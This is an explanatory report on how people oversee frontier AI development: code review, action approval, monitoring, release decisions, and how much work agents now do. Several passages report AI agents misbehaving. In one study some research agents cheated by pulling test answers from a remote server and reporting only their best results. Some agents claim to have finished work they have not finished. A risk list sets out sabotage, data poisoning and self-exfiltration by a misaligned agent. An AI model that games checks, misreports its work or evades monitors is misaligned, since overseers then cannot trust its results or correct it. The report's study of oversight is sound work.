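# Human Oversight in Frontier Model Development

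## What does human oversight of model development consist of?

Human oversight of frontier model development is the work people do to direct, check, approve and take responsibility for the development of the most capable AI models. The companies that make these models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are called frontier developers. A few years ago, their engineers wrote the code and ran the experiments themselves, and colleagues reviewed each other's work as they would at any software firm. Agents now do much of that work. An agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by running code and using tools, sometimes for hours, while a person may supply little more than the goal.

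### From research question to release

Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* divides model development into engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure, overseeing training) and research (deciding which experiments to run and interpreting the results). The two are interleaved, but each model goes through roughly the same stages.

Human oversight begins with the choice of research question. Researchers might propose a new training method, a different mix of data, or a fix for a behaviour that users complained about. There is never enough computing power for every idea, so people decide which ones get staff and chips. According to Anthropic's essay, its model Claude falls well short of people at this kind of judgement.

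The next stage is writing the code, which developers keep in shared codebases. To change a codebase, a person or agent submits a pull request, which is a proposed change that others can examine before it is added. The human decision at this stage is whether to accept the change, which is called merging it.

A model first learns from enormous amounts of text, then trains in reinforcement learning environments, which are tasks that a program scores automatically. Training strengthens whatever behavior scored well. If the scoring has a flaw, the model can learn to exploit it, which researchers call reward hacking. So people must also decide which data and environments are fit to train on. Anthropic's April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview describes a screening process that looks for such flaws before training starts. The process led to fixes in many environments, but it missed some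 faulty ones, and the model trained on them.

Once the data is ready, people decide whether to launch the training run. After launch, they decide whether to continue, return to an earlier saved version or stop. AI agents can also help with this work. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno et al., 2026) quotes OpenAI's disclosure that its researchers used its coding agent, Codex, to monitor and debug the training run for Codex releases.

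Evaluation measures what the model can do and how it behaves, but people have to decide which results to believe. That takes some effort when models also do the scoring. Anthropic used Claude models extensively as graders and monitors for Mythos Preview, and its researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts themselves to check whether those graders had missed anything important.

The release decisions come last, and there are usually two. The company first lets its own staff and systems use the model, and it may later let outsiders use it.

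### Why the internal release matters

Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) limit the term to systems available only to the developer. They expect the most advanced systems to be used internally first, and some never to be released. Charnock and colleagues also include publicly available models, because these may do privileged work inside the company, such as AI research, generating training data, running evaluations or maintaining core infrastructure. Their wider definition is more useful for oversight because the risk comes from what the model can access, and a public launch does not remove that access.

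*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) contrasts a public chatbot, which cannot execute code on the company's servers or modify its production systems, with an internal research system, which may be able to do both. For internal research, companies also keep "helpful-only" versions of their models designed to comply with any request.

Anthropic's risk report lists what an agent in that position could do if it were misaligned, meaning that it pursued goals its developers did not intend. It could do deliberately poor work on safety research, or undermine a particular safety project. It could plant a hidden weakness in code for a later model to exploit, or poison the data on which later models train. It could copy itself out of the company, or set up unauthorised copies that keep running inside it. Anthropic thought Mythos Preview unlikely to attempt any of this and rated the overall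 risk very low, though higher than for earlier models. Almost all of these actions could happen before a public launch. An agent that poisoned training data would do its damage through the later model, and executives deciding whether to release that model might be relying on tests that the same agent helped to write.

Developers do not release every model they build. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report disclosed an internal system, Model 2, that the company has no plans to release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Outsiders can see little of how developers use such models. *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 workshop report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the public evidence on automated AI research as almost entirely dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".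 Much of what is publicly known about a developer's internal oversight therefore comes from the developer itself.

### One task, from request to merge

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the controls of a generic frontier developer from public documents. They warn that a particular company may not have all of them. Suppose a researcher at a company that does have them all notices that a training program wastes time reloading the same files, and asks an agent to fix it. The task might go like this.

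1. The researcher writes the request and decides what the agent may touch. The agent may run in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to limit what it can reach. Any access she withholds now is access she need not worry about later.
2. The agent reads the code and reasons in writing about what to do. This written reasoning is its chain of thought. The researcher can read it and redirect the agent before anything has changed.
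3. The agent starts issuing commands. Those that begin with a pre-approved prefix run at once, and the rest usually wait for a person's permission. For its most autonomous internal uses, Anthropic relies on sandboxes or on automated classifiers that can block an action, so a command may run without anyone having looked at it.
4. While the agent works, the researcher can look in, correct it, take over or stop it.
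5. The agent opens a pull request, with its own account of what it changed and why. At Anthropic a Claude model reads proposed changes for common errors, obvious security holes and mismatches between the stated purpose and the actual effect. Where appropriate, automatic tests check that new infrastructure code does not break certain security rules.
6. A human reviewer approves the change, asks for another attempt or rejects it. Approval lets the merge go ahead.
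7. Afterwards a monitor may examine the trajectory. A monitor is an automated system, usually another model, that looks for unwanted behaviour, and a trajectory is the full record of the session: what the agent saw, reasoned and did. Staff look into the worst cases and can undo the change.

A person could step in at any of these seven points, but the work stops and waits for someone only at the merge and at commands outside the approved list.

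Some code may never be merged at all. Anthropic notes that research code reaches its main codebase less consistently than infrastructure code does. An agent can write a script for an experiment, run it once and never submit it. If a researcher then copies the resulting number into a presentation, she has relied on code that nobody reviewed.

The person's share of the middle steps can also be very small. Anthropic's essay describes a routine software upgrade that made training jobs crash by the tens of thousands. While the crashes continued, an engineer gave Claude the problem, a little text and access to the cluster, the company's pool of computers, and left Claude to work out the method. Claude tested one setting at a time, isolated an obscure debugging flag, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic says it would normally take two or three days.

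### In the loop, on the loop, and neither

A human is in the loop when work cannot proceed past some step until a person approves it. Merging code is the standard example. Another is Anthropic's rule that a second employee must approve requests for access to model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

A human is "on the loop" when work proceeds by default while they watch and can stop it. For example, an engineer might leave an agent to debug a failing job and check its progress now and then.

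Development with no human involvement, where nobody approves or watches the work, would mean a system that finds a problem, decides what to do, and builds, tests and deploys a solution by itself. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, a news report of September 2026, gives this as the meaning of AL5, the top level of a scale devised by the research group Epoch AI. Anthropic rates its own research and development on that scale and says none of the work it measured has reached AL5. At AL4, one level down, a model completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL3, according to Raj in *AI is now building AI*, it does large chunks of the work under close human direction.

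Epoch's scale mostly measures who does the work, not how much oversight the work gets. At AL4, an agent can do nearly all of a task and still need a person to approve the merge, while an agent at AL3 might work under close direction on a script that no second person ever sees.

The answer also depends on the size of the step. According to Mint, Anthropic says an automated monitor checks every action by the agents on its most-used internal platform before the action runs. Most single actions, then, involve no human. The researcher may be on the loop for the whole session, and a reviewer may be in the loop for the pull request at the end. A company's claim that it keeps humans in the loop is therefore not very informative unless it specifies the step.

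### Four checks that catch different things

People tend to run several activities together under the name "human review". They differ in what someone examines and when.

| Check | What someone examines | When | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code review | A proposed change | Before it merges | Rejection, or another attempt |
| Action approval | A single command or access request | Before the agent carries it out | Refusal |
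| Monitoring | The agent's actions or whole trajectory | Before an action, or after the session | A block, an alert to staff, a reversal |
| Release decision | A whole model | Before internal or public use | Delay, restriction, no release |

Each form of oversight misses some problems that the others may catch. Anthropic reports two incidents in which Mythos Preview inadvertently deleted large numbers of jobs on the company's cluster. Code review would not have prevented them, because deleting a job does not involve a pull request. Someone who approves commands one at a time could have refused the deletion, but might also approve twenty edits that look harmless and together introduce a bug. A monitor that searches for misconduct can miss a badly designed experiment that was run honestly. The executives who decide on a release depend on what the evaluators, reviewers and monitors found.

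### What the person is there for

Any of these checks can serve several purposes at once, and the case for having a person do it depends on which purpose is meant.

Human oversight includes setting the direction of research. Anthropic's essay describes a project in which Claude agents investigated an open problem in AI safety and designed every experiment, while people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. The case for keeping people in that role rests partly on skill, and that part would weaken if models came to pick better problems. It also rests on authority, because even a model with excellent judgement would be working towards somebody's goals, and no benchmark can settle whose goals those should be.

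How much a human reviewer helps catch errors is an empirical question, and the answer could change from one model to the next. The person adds little if an automated reviewer finds more defects than the person does and does not tend to miss the same errors as the agent that wrote the code.

Requiring a person to approve risky steps, such as access to model weights, is useful even if that person is no cleverer than the agent, because the agent then cannot complete the step alone. A more capable agent strengthens the case for requiring this approval, at least until there is good evidence that the agent can be trusted with the step.

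Finally, someone has to be accountable for decisions, able to explain them afterwards and exposed to consequences if they were bad. This has to be a person, because a model cannot lose its job or pay a fine. There is little public information about who is accountable. Carlucci and colleagues list four duties that appear in published documents with no one named to perform them: keeping access policy up to date, assessing catastrophic risk and summarising it each quarter, reporting incidents, and pausing or restricting a model. They also found a named officer who can authorise temporary internal deployment before an audit is complete, but no one named who can withdraw it. They note that companies may have assigned these responsibilities internally without outsiders knowing. But California law requires the risk assessments and quarterly summaries, so one would expect someone to be publicly named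 as responsible for them.

A person may therefore no longer be needed to find the bugs in a pull request but may still be needed to take responsibility for merging it.

A human check can be necessary without being sufficient. It is necessary if removing it would make the outcome unacceptably worse, and sufficient if the risk that remains with it in place is acceptable. Reviewers who miss a great many bugs are not enough to make a company's code safe, but the company may still need them. Carlucci and colleagues point to delay as one way a sound control can fail. OpenAI has reported reviewing its coding agents' activity within about 30 minutes, and an agent can do a lot in that time. Someone must have the authority to halt the agent, but that authority is useless if the alert arrives after the damage is done.

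Anthropic said in its April 2026 safety case that there was no critical part of its research and development in which it trusted Claude without human review of the work and other checks. It counted this distrust as a moderate protection against a model that quietly sabotages safety research, but it expects the protection to weaken as models become more reliable. Staff who rarely find mistakes have less reason to look for them, and a sabotaging model would benefit from the reduced scrutiny.

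## How much of the work do AI agents do, and which decisions stay with people?

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published figures for how much of their development work agents now do. None of these figures quite measures how many of the choices that shape a model still come from people, which would be the most useful thing to know for judging oversight. Most of the public figures start with code because it is the easiest thing to count.

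### Lines of code

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged. Before the company released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. Anthropic counts the lines merged to production that it can attribute to Claude. It considers the figure conservative because its tracking misses some of Claude's lines and the remainder includes code that ordinary programs generate automatically. Its leaders have publicly estimated the share at 90% or more when scripts and experimental code are included.

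The share of code written by Claude also doesn't show who made the decisions. Code counts as Claude's whether an engineer dictated the design of every function or just described a broken export button in one sentence and left the rest to Claude.

Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, after the rate had been flat since 2021. It calls the increase "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", since lines of code measure quantity, not quality. Some of the new code is also work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude shipped over 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. Anthropic would not have spent four years of an engineer's time on those fixes,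 so it makes little sense to count them as four years saved.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined how much research speeds up when code is produced eight times faster. He concluded that coding agents alone have more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. His calculation assumes that each line of code is as good as it was before 2025 and no more verbose. Others at METR disagree with him. He notes that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did.

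Staff surveys give higher estimates. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with the model Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower. METR (2026) had already found that an earlier staff survey, which Anthropic used in its February risk report, provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It objected to the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing, and its own research had shown that people's answers to such surveys can be badly calibrated.

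### Who leads the work

Two of Anthropic's measures get closer to the question of who is steering, and both rely on Claude as the judge.

The first is the success rate of Claude Code sessions. A session counts as a success if the agent clearly did what the user asked without needing corrections. On the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer has no clear specification and isn't sure what the answer looks like, the rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic warns that changes in what people ask for can move the rate in the short term. A judge may also mistake a failed session for a success, because an engineer who accepts a subtly wrong answer makes no correction.

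The second is the R&D Automation Index, a prototype Anthropic published in September 2026. It uses Epoch AI's scale, which starts at AL0, where AI plays no part. Anthropic says the AI "leads" at AL4, meaning that it does most of the task while a person supervises. Mint reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, and that more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. This implies that roughly two-thirds was at AL3, where a person directs the AI closely.

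Claude can write four-fifths of the code but lead only a quarter of the work partly because an agent that implements a researcher's detailed plan adds to the code share but does not reach AL4.

Anthropic produced the ratings by giving its own models internal work records, including Slack messages and other documents. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. The records may also skew the result, because agents leave a written trace of nearly everything they do, while two researchers who settle a project's direction in conversation may leave none. The percentage also depends on how someone divides the work, since a six-month project could count as one task or two hundred. The rise from under 1% to 26% is probably too large for these problems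 to fully explain, but if a rival reported 20% or 35%, we would learn very little about which company was further along.

At AL4, "supervises" can hardly mean that a person watches each agent. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform.

### Agent hours at OpenAI

OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses the term for a system that does clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled person a few days. OpenAI could therefore reach the goal while people still gave the system a great deal of direction.

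By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, according to the company's headline measure. Until June, agents ran for less total time than people worked. OpenAI adds up the hours that all its agents spend running and converts them into eight-hour days, so an agent that spends four hours on a dead end adds half a workday to the total. *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (Jungco, 2026) points out that the ratio amounts to 24.8 agent-hours per human workday and does not establish that researchers get 3.1 times as much done.

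OpenAI also reports that each active experimenter ran more experiments in August than in any month since tracking began in January 2025. The number rose along with the use of agents, but the company's computing power also grew a lot over the same period, which makes their effects hard to separate.

OpenAI found that, over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful agent tasks that would have taken a person an estimated four to eight hours. It used an AI classifier to estimate how long each task would have taken a person and whether the agent succeeded. OpenAI left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain, and its count of interventions may not distinguish a one-word nudge from a correction that rescued the task.

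OpenAI's figure isn't directly comparable to Anthropic's 76% because the two companies define success differently. Anthropic counts a task as successful only if the agent needed no corrections, while OpenAI counts it even if a person had to intervene. Many of OpenAI's successes might therefore count as failures under Anthropic's definition.

OpenAI also sorted the text its agents produced by type of work, using Epoch AI's list of AI research tasks, which runs from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. Research and infrastructure code was the largest category in January. By August every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring training runs. One team stopped holding office hours for researchers with broken experiments after attendance fell. High-level planning remained a very small fraction of the agents' output.

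That last result is weaker evidence of human control than it first appears, because describing a decision takes much less text than writing code. An agent could choose every experiment in a project in a few paragraphs and still devote nearly all its output to programming. OpenAI provides better evidence by stating plainly that people still choose what its research should aim at, which ideas and findings deserve more work, and when to scale up, pause or release a system. But the company is describing its own practice, and outsiders have no way to check it.

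### An outside estimate

According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), a Spanish-language news report, researchers from METR, an outside group, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 with access to internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models. They published their findings on 5 November.

METR did not try to measure the share of work that agents do. It asked how much faster Anthropic's models were improving, and why. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the central estimate: by October 2026 the models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of the period from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. It was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change, and Infobae reports that it attributed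 about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, again with a lot of uncertainty. (That is 80% of the *extra* speed. It does not mean that AI was responsible for 80% of the progress.)

Anthropic's staff would have guessed much more than a doubling. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal Slack polls, users of the most capable internal model said they were around 12 times as productive as without AI. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. People had put little effort into their answers, and a researcher who works faster may still have to wait for computing power, a colleague's results or code review.

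Staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mostly by assisting people, and less through fully autonomous contributions. METR saw some signs that the autonomous share would soon grow. In a reply reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

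Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, but argued that the details would have shown other developers how to go faster. METR also acknowledged that its measure covers tasks that are easy to verify, so the measure may overstate the real improvement.

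METR agreed with Anthropic in a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

### Choosing the next step

People are usually said to still contribute judgement, such as knowing which problem matters, which result to believe and when to give up. Anthropic tested a small part of this using Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers were investigating something open-ended, such as a training run that kept crashing. In 129 of these sessions, it found a moment where the researcher chose a direction that sent the session off course before it recovered. It showed various Claude models the session up to that moment and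 asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model or the researcher had picked the better step.

The judge preferred the suggestion from Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, 51% of the time. The figure rose to 64% for Mythos Preview in April 2026.

Anthropic acknowledges that it chose these moments because the researcher had done badly, which makes the models look better by comparison. So it ran the same test on 127 other moments where the researcher's next move had been strong, and the judge rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time.

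Together, the two results give a rough estimate of how often the model beats the human. Suppose every moment in a session belongs to one group or the other, and let *p* be the share that are detours. The model then beats the human in a fraction 0.64*p* + 0.20(1 − *p*) of all moments, which exceeds one half only when *p* is above about 0.68. Researchers would have to be going wrong at more than two-thirds of their decision points for the model to beat them more than half the time. This estimate is crude because many real moments fall somewhere between the two groups, and a suggestion that fails to beat a strong human move might still be just as good.

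The trend is more informative than the level, but the sample is small. With 129 moments, chance could shift each percentage by about eight points either way. The judge is also from the same model family as the models it judges.

Even so, the 64% could matter in practice. A researcher on a detour doesn't know it, and a second opinion that is usually better at those moments could save days of work. But the model will also offer second opinions when the researcher is right, and she has no judge with hindsight to tell her which case she is in. She still has to decide when to take the model's advice.

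### Studies that agents ran themselves

A harder test is to give agents a whole research project. The published attempts have gone very differently, and the reasons are instructive.

In April 2026, Anthropic published a project on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Researchers measured the gap between how well the weak supervisor did alone and how well the strong model did when trained on correct answers, then scored each method by how much of that gap it recovered. If the two results were 60 and 80, a method that reached 70 would recover half the gap. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. Claude agents recovered 97%, using 800 cumulative hours and about $18,000 of computing.

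The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and the scoring. The agents also had far more working time than the two researchers, and their result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

Anthropic extended the idea in August 2026 by asking Claude to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in AI models, including deception, sycophancy and privacy violations. For each one, Claude searched the literature, proposed a method and training data, trained a model, tested it, and repeated the process. Claude closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the behaviour. Its best methods also worked on tests it had never seen and on somewhat larger models.

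Anthropic compared these results with proposals from 28 human safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. On deception, Claude's runs closed 85% of the gap on average, while the proposals of six experienced researchers closed 20%. But Claude's best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal. The researchers also had to submit their methods without testing and improving them, while Claude made more than 150 attempts in one run. Anthropic does not treat this as a direct comparison. It sees the study as support for a workflow in which Claude finds promising methods and people refine them.

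Claude's methods were mostly not new. On sycophancy, 98% of its proposals used one published technique, which Claude then improved by repeated trial.

Some of the agents also cheated. Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.8 as a monitor to read about 1,600 transcripts from the study, and it found cheating attempts in 39 (2.4%). Anthropic had recently learned that Claude can cheat by extracting the test's answers from a remote server and by reporting only its best results. The monitor depends on agents revealing their intentions in their written reasoning, so Anthropic is only cautiously optimistic that it caught most cases. In a study meant to make models safer, a method that scores well because the agent saw the answers could be worse than no method, since somebody might use it.

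In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on research that has no ready-made score. They chose two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not made public. They gave an agent each paper's central question, six days, $3,000 of credit for running the model, extra computing for experiments and full access to the web. The papers' original authors then reviewed the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

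The agents, which ran on Opus 4.8, did all the engineering without help. The authors rejected both of the agents' papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed directions much like the authors' own, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as substantive findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and finished with more than half of the model budget unspent, although their instructions encouraged them to use it.

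The agents repeatedly sent their drafts to AI reviewers, and none of the reviews recommended acceptance. The reviews included many of the objections that the human authors later made. The agents needed to run a better study, but they mostly responded by adding caveats to their existing findings.

This result is tentative because it rests on only two papers, and because the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have favoured their own approach to the question. The software around the model could have caused the failures, although Kirgis and colleagues saw nearly all of them again when they repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and its own coding software. Developers have also released stronger models since. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a newer test, published on 17 November 2026, of Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on real tasks from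 Epoch's own work. None of the six met Epoch's standard for an employee.

The agents in Anthropic's two studies could find out within hours whether an idea had worked, because people had already decided what "worked" meant. The agents in the NeurIPS experiment had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer, and did it badly. As in the two studies, people set the goal and the measure of success in advance for a test that Anthropic repeats with each new model, which is to make a small training program run as fast as possible. Mythos Preview averaged a 52-fold speedup in April 2026, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold.

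The claim that judgement remains human is broadly right at present, if judgement means choosing the question and deciding what would settle it. But people and agents now share the many small choices inside an investigation, so the claim is less accurate there.

### Who decides what

Anthropic doubts that the work still left to people will slow progress much. In its view, most advances come from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. Even if Claude never learns to choose good problems, each researcher will direct far more work than before. The company also thinks models may eventually acquire research taste, as they have other skills they once lacked.

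When the same number of people direct several times as much work, each human decision covers more activity that nobody has looked at. This is already a concern for oversight. Anthropic reports that code review has become a bottleneck, and one of its employees, who was presumably still choosing the goals, described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

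The table shows how work is divided between AI agents and people, based on the evidence as of late 2026. "Shared" means that agents often make the choice but people still correct or overrule them.

| Decision or task | Who does it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code for the shared codebase | Agents, mostly | Over 80% of merged code at Anthropic |
| Improving a method against a fixed score | Agents | The 52-fold speedup and the weak-to-strong project |
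| Fixing broken experiments and infrastructure | Agents, increasingly | Falling demand for human help at OpenAI |
| Designing experiments for a given question | Shared | Strong results with a fixed score, but two rejections in Kirgis and colleagues |
| Choosing the next step in an investigation | Shared | Models preferred in 64% of human detours, but in about 20% of strong human moves |
| Deciding whether a result can be trusted | Shared, with people having the last word | Claude acts as judge in several studies, and some research agents cheated |
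| Choosing research questions and priorities | People | OpenAI's account of its own practice, and Anthropic's agent-run studies |
| Deciding what counts as success | People | People wrote the rubric or chose the benchmarks in Anthropic's studies |
| Scaling up, pausing or deploying a model | People | OpenAI's account of its own practice |

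## How is agents' code reviewed, and does human review still work?

Engineers reviewed each other's code long before agents wrote any of it. They did this to find bugs, but it also taught them how the codebase worked, so more than one person could fix a given part. At a company where agents write most of the code, review may be the only time a person looks at a change.

### What each step can catch

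In the earlier example, a researcher's training program keeps reloading the same files. Suppose the agent fixes this by adding a cache, which keeps a copy of the files in memory, but the cache has a bug. When another team updates the files overnight, the program doesn't crash but keeps training the model on yesterday's copy.

The easiest place to prevent this is the task description. If the researcher mentions that the files change every night, the agent will probably allow for it. If she leaves this out because everyone on her team already knows it, the agent has to find out or guess. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. 65% said they step in because an agent has misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, and about half said they do so because it changed more than they had asked for.

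Some developers have the agent propose a plan before it edits anything. A plan is short enough to read in full, and a researcher who reads "keep the files in memory" might ask what happens when the files change. But the agent can still write faulty code from a sound plan.

Permissions limit what the agent can do while it works. They could stop it from deleting the files or reading passwords, but they would do nothing about the cache, because the researcher wants the agent to edit the program.

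The agent then edits the code and runs tests, which catch the mistakes that somebody thought to test for. If the agent also wrote the tests, it may well have tried the cache only on files that never change, and every test will pass. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team that spent five months building an internal product without writing any code by hand. OpenAI's Codex wrote the product, its tests, the configuration of its automatic checks and the tools for observing how it runs, so one misunderstanding could affect all of them. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 41% of developers also said they often encounter agents that claim to have finished when they haven't.

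An automated reviewer can follow a function through dozens of files and could detect that the cache never checks for new versions. But it probably won't have information about the nightly updates unless someone has written them down where it can look. A human reviewer might know about them from talking to the other team, but she has to read the change closely enough to notice the problem. In the survey, 55% of developers had difficulty reviewing large changes or changes across several files, and 51% found it hard to spot problems in plausible-looking code.

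Merging adds no further check. After the merge, a company can release the change in stages, for example to a few users or on one small training job, and see whether anything breaks. A small job that finishes in an afternoon would never read an updated file, so it would not reveal this bug. If someone finds the bug later, the company can roll back to the earlier version of the code, which usually fixes a website but may not fix a model. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) points out that once a flaw has got into a trained model, the company has to retrain to remove it, and may never detect it in the first place.

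Frontier developers have documented some of these steps much better than others. Anthropic has described its sandboxes, command classifiers, security tests and automated reviewer, and the human approval that follows. Lopopolo reports that the OpenAI product is in staged release, with daily internal users and external alpha testers. The figures above on misunderstood tasks and difficult reviews come from the wider software industry. Bodkin and colleagues found that no frontier developer publishes figures on how well its staff understand what agents produce.

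### Claude as a reviewer

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a system that sends a team of agents to examine a pull request. The company runs it on nearly all its own pull requests, and the share receiving substantive review comments has risen from 16% to 54% since it began doing so. Anthropic says its customers had reported that many pull requests were skimmed rather than read carefully. The agents cannot approve changes, and the company says approval is "still a human call".

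The rise from 16% to 54% shows that the reviewer comments a lot, but not how often its comments are correct or led anyone to change the code.

Anthropic looked back at the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chat website, and found that an automated review of every change by Claude would have caught roughly a third of them before they reached users. This is impressive, because skilled engineers had missed all of them. But the test can't show that Claude reviews better than people do, because it leaves out the bugs that engineers caught in time, and Claude might have missed some of those. The test also covers only a website, where serious bugs tend to be noticed quickly, whereas a flaw in training code can go unnoticed for months.

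InfoQ (2026) quotes one user's reaction to the launch, that having Claude review code that Claude wrote "does not even meet minimum safety standard". That seems too strong, because a second copy of the model, starting fresh, can catch a slip that the first copy made in the middle of a long session. The objection is stronger for bugs that come from gaps in the model's knowledge or from mistakes it makes consistently, since both copies will then get them wrong. Anthropic could measure this by planting comparable bugs in code by Claude and code by people, and comparing how many the reviewer finds. Nir Zabari, an AI researcher quoted in the same article, complained that the launch gave a cost of $15 to $25 but no technical details, such as what each agent looks for.

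Human approval at Anthropic may also involve less reading of code than the term suggests. Bodkin and colleagues cite Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, who described stages of AI adoption and put Anthropic at step 3 and "pushing toward 4". At step 3, automatic reviews and controls on what agents receive act as the guardrails, and people manage by exception. A person can still approve every change while studying only the few that are flagged.

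### Why faster coding makes review the bottleneck

Anthropic explains its own bottleneck with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If one step takes a fraction *p* of a process's total time and becomes *s* times faster, the whole process becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster.

Suppose an engineer spends 20 hours of a 40-hour week coding, 8 reviewing and 12 on everything else. If agents make coding ten times faster, those 20 hours shrink to 2. The same work then takes 22 hours instead of 40, so the engineer is about 1.8 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, reviewing and everything else would still take 20 hours, so the engineer would be only twice as fast.

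If the engineer stopped reviewing altogether, the work would take 14 hours, a speedup of about 2.9. Halving the review time would give a speedup of 2.2. Once agents have made coding fast, a manager who looks only at output therefore has far more to gain from cutting human review than from any further improvement in the agents' coding speed.

In practice, people use the time they save to produce more. If the engineer fills her 40 hours at the new pace, she completes 1.8 times as many changes, and reviewing them to the old standard takes about 14.5 hours a week instead of 8. If she limits review to 8 hours, each change gets a little over half the attention it used to.

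Anthropic reports an eightfold rise in merged code. At that volume, with the shares assumed here and the same time spent on each line, reviewing would take 64 hours a week, which is more than a 40-hour working week allows. The company would have to hire reviewers, hold back code, let models do more of the reviewing, or have people read less carefully.

### The same attention, spread over more code

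*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized business software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

The average active developer at the company opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. To estimate how much of that increase was due to AI, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI tools with the change among developers whose use stayed the same that month. Their preferred estimate is that the tools, at the April 2026 level of use, raised output to 1.46 times what it would otherwise have been. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose for themselves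 when to start using the tools and how much to use them.

Across the company, the number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%. People also commented less often in the reviews they still did. They left written comments on about 39% of pull requests at the start and 21% at the end, while the share they approved without comment stayed at around half.

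The typical reviewer wrote comments in about three reviews a month throughout the study. Reviewers did as much careful reviewing as before, and they approved the extra pull requests without comment.

Bodkin and colleagues found something similar in public repositories belonging to 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. Among regular contributors, the median increase in code submitted was 183% between early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Over the same period, human comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of their earlier level on pull requests with no sign of AI use, and to 36% on those with signs of it. Together, these figures suggest that total comments per contributor held steady or rose slightly (2.83 × 0.46 is about 1.3, and 2.83 × 0.36 is about 1.0). This estimate is rough because it combines a median with a pooled rate that covers only reviewed changes, but it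 is consistent with He and colleagues' result. People seem to have a fairly fixed amount of attention for review, and they now have far more code to review.

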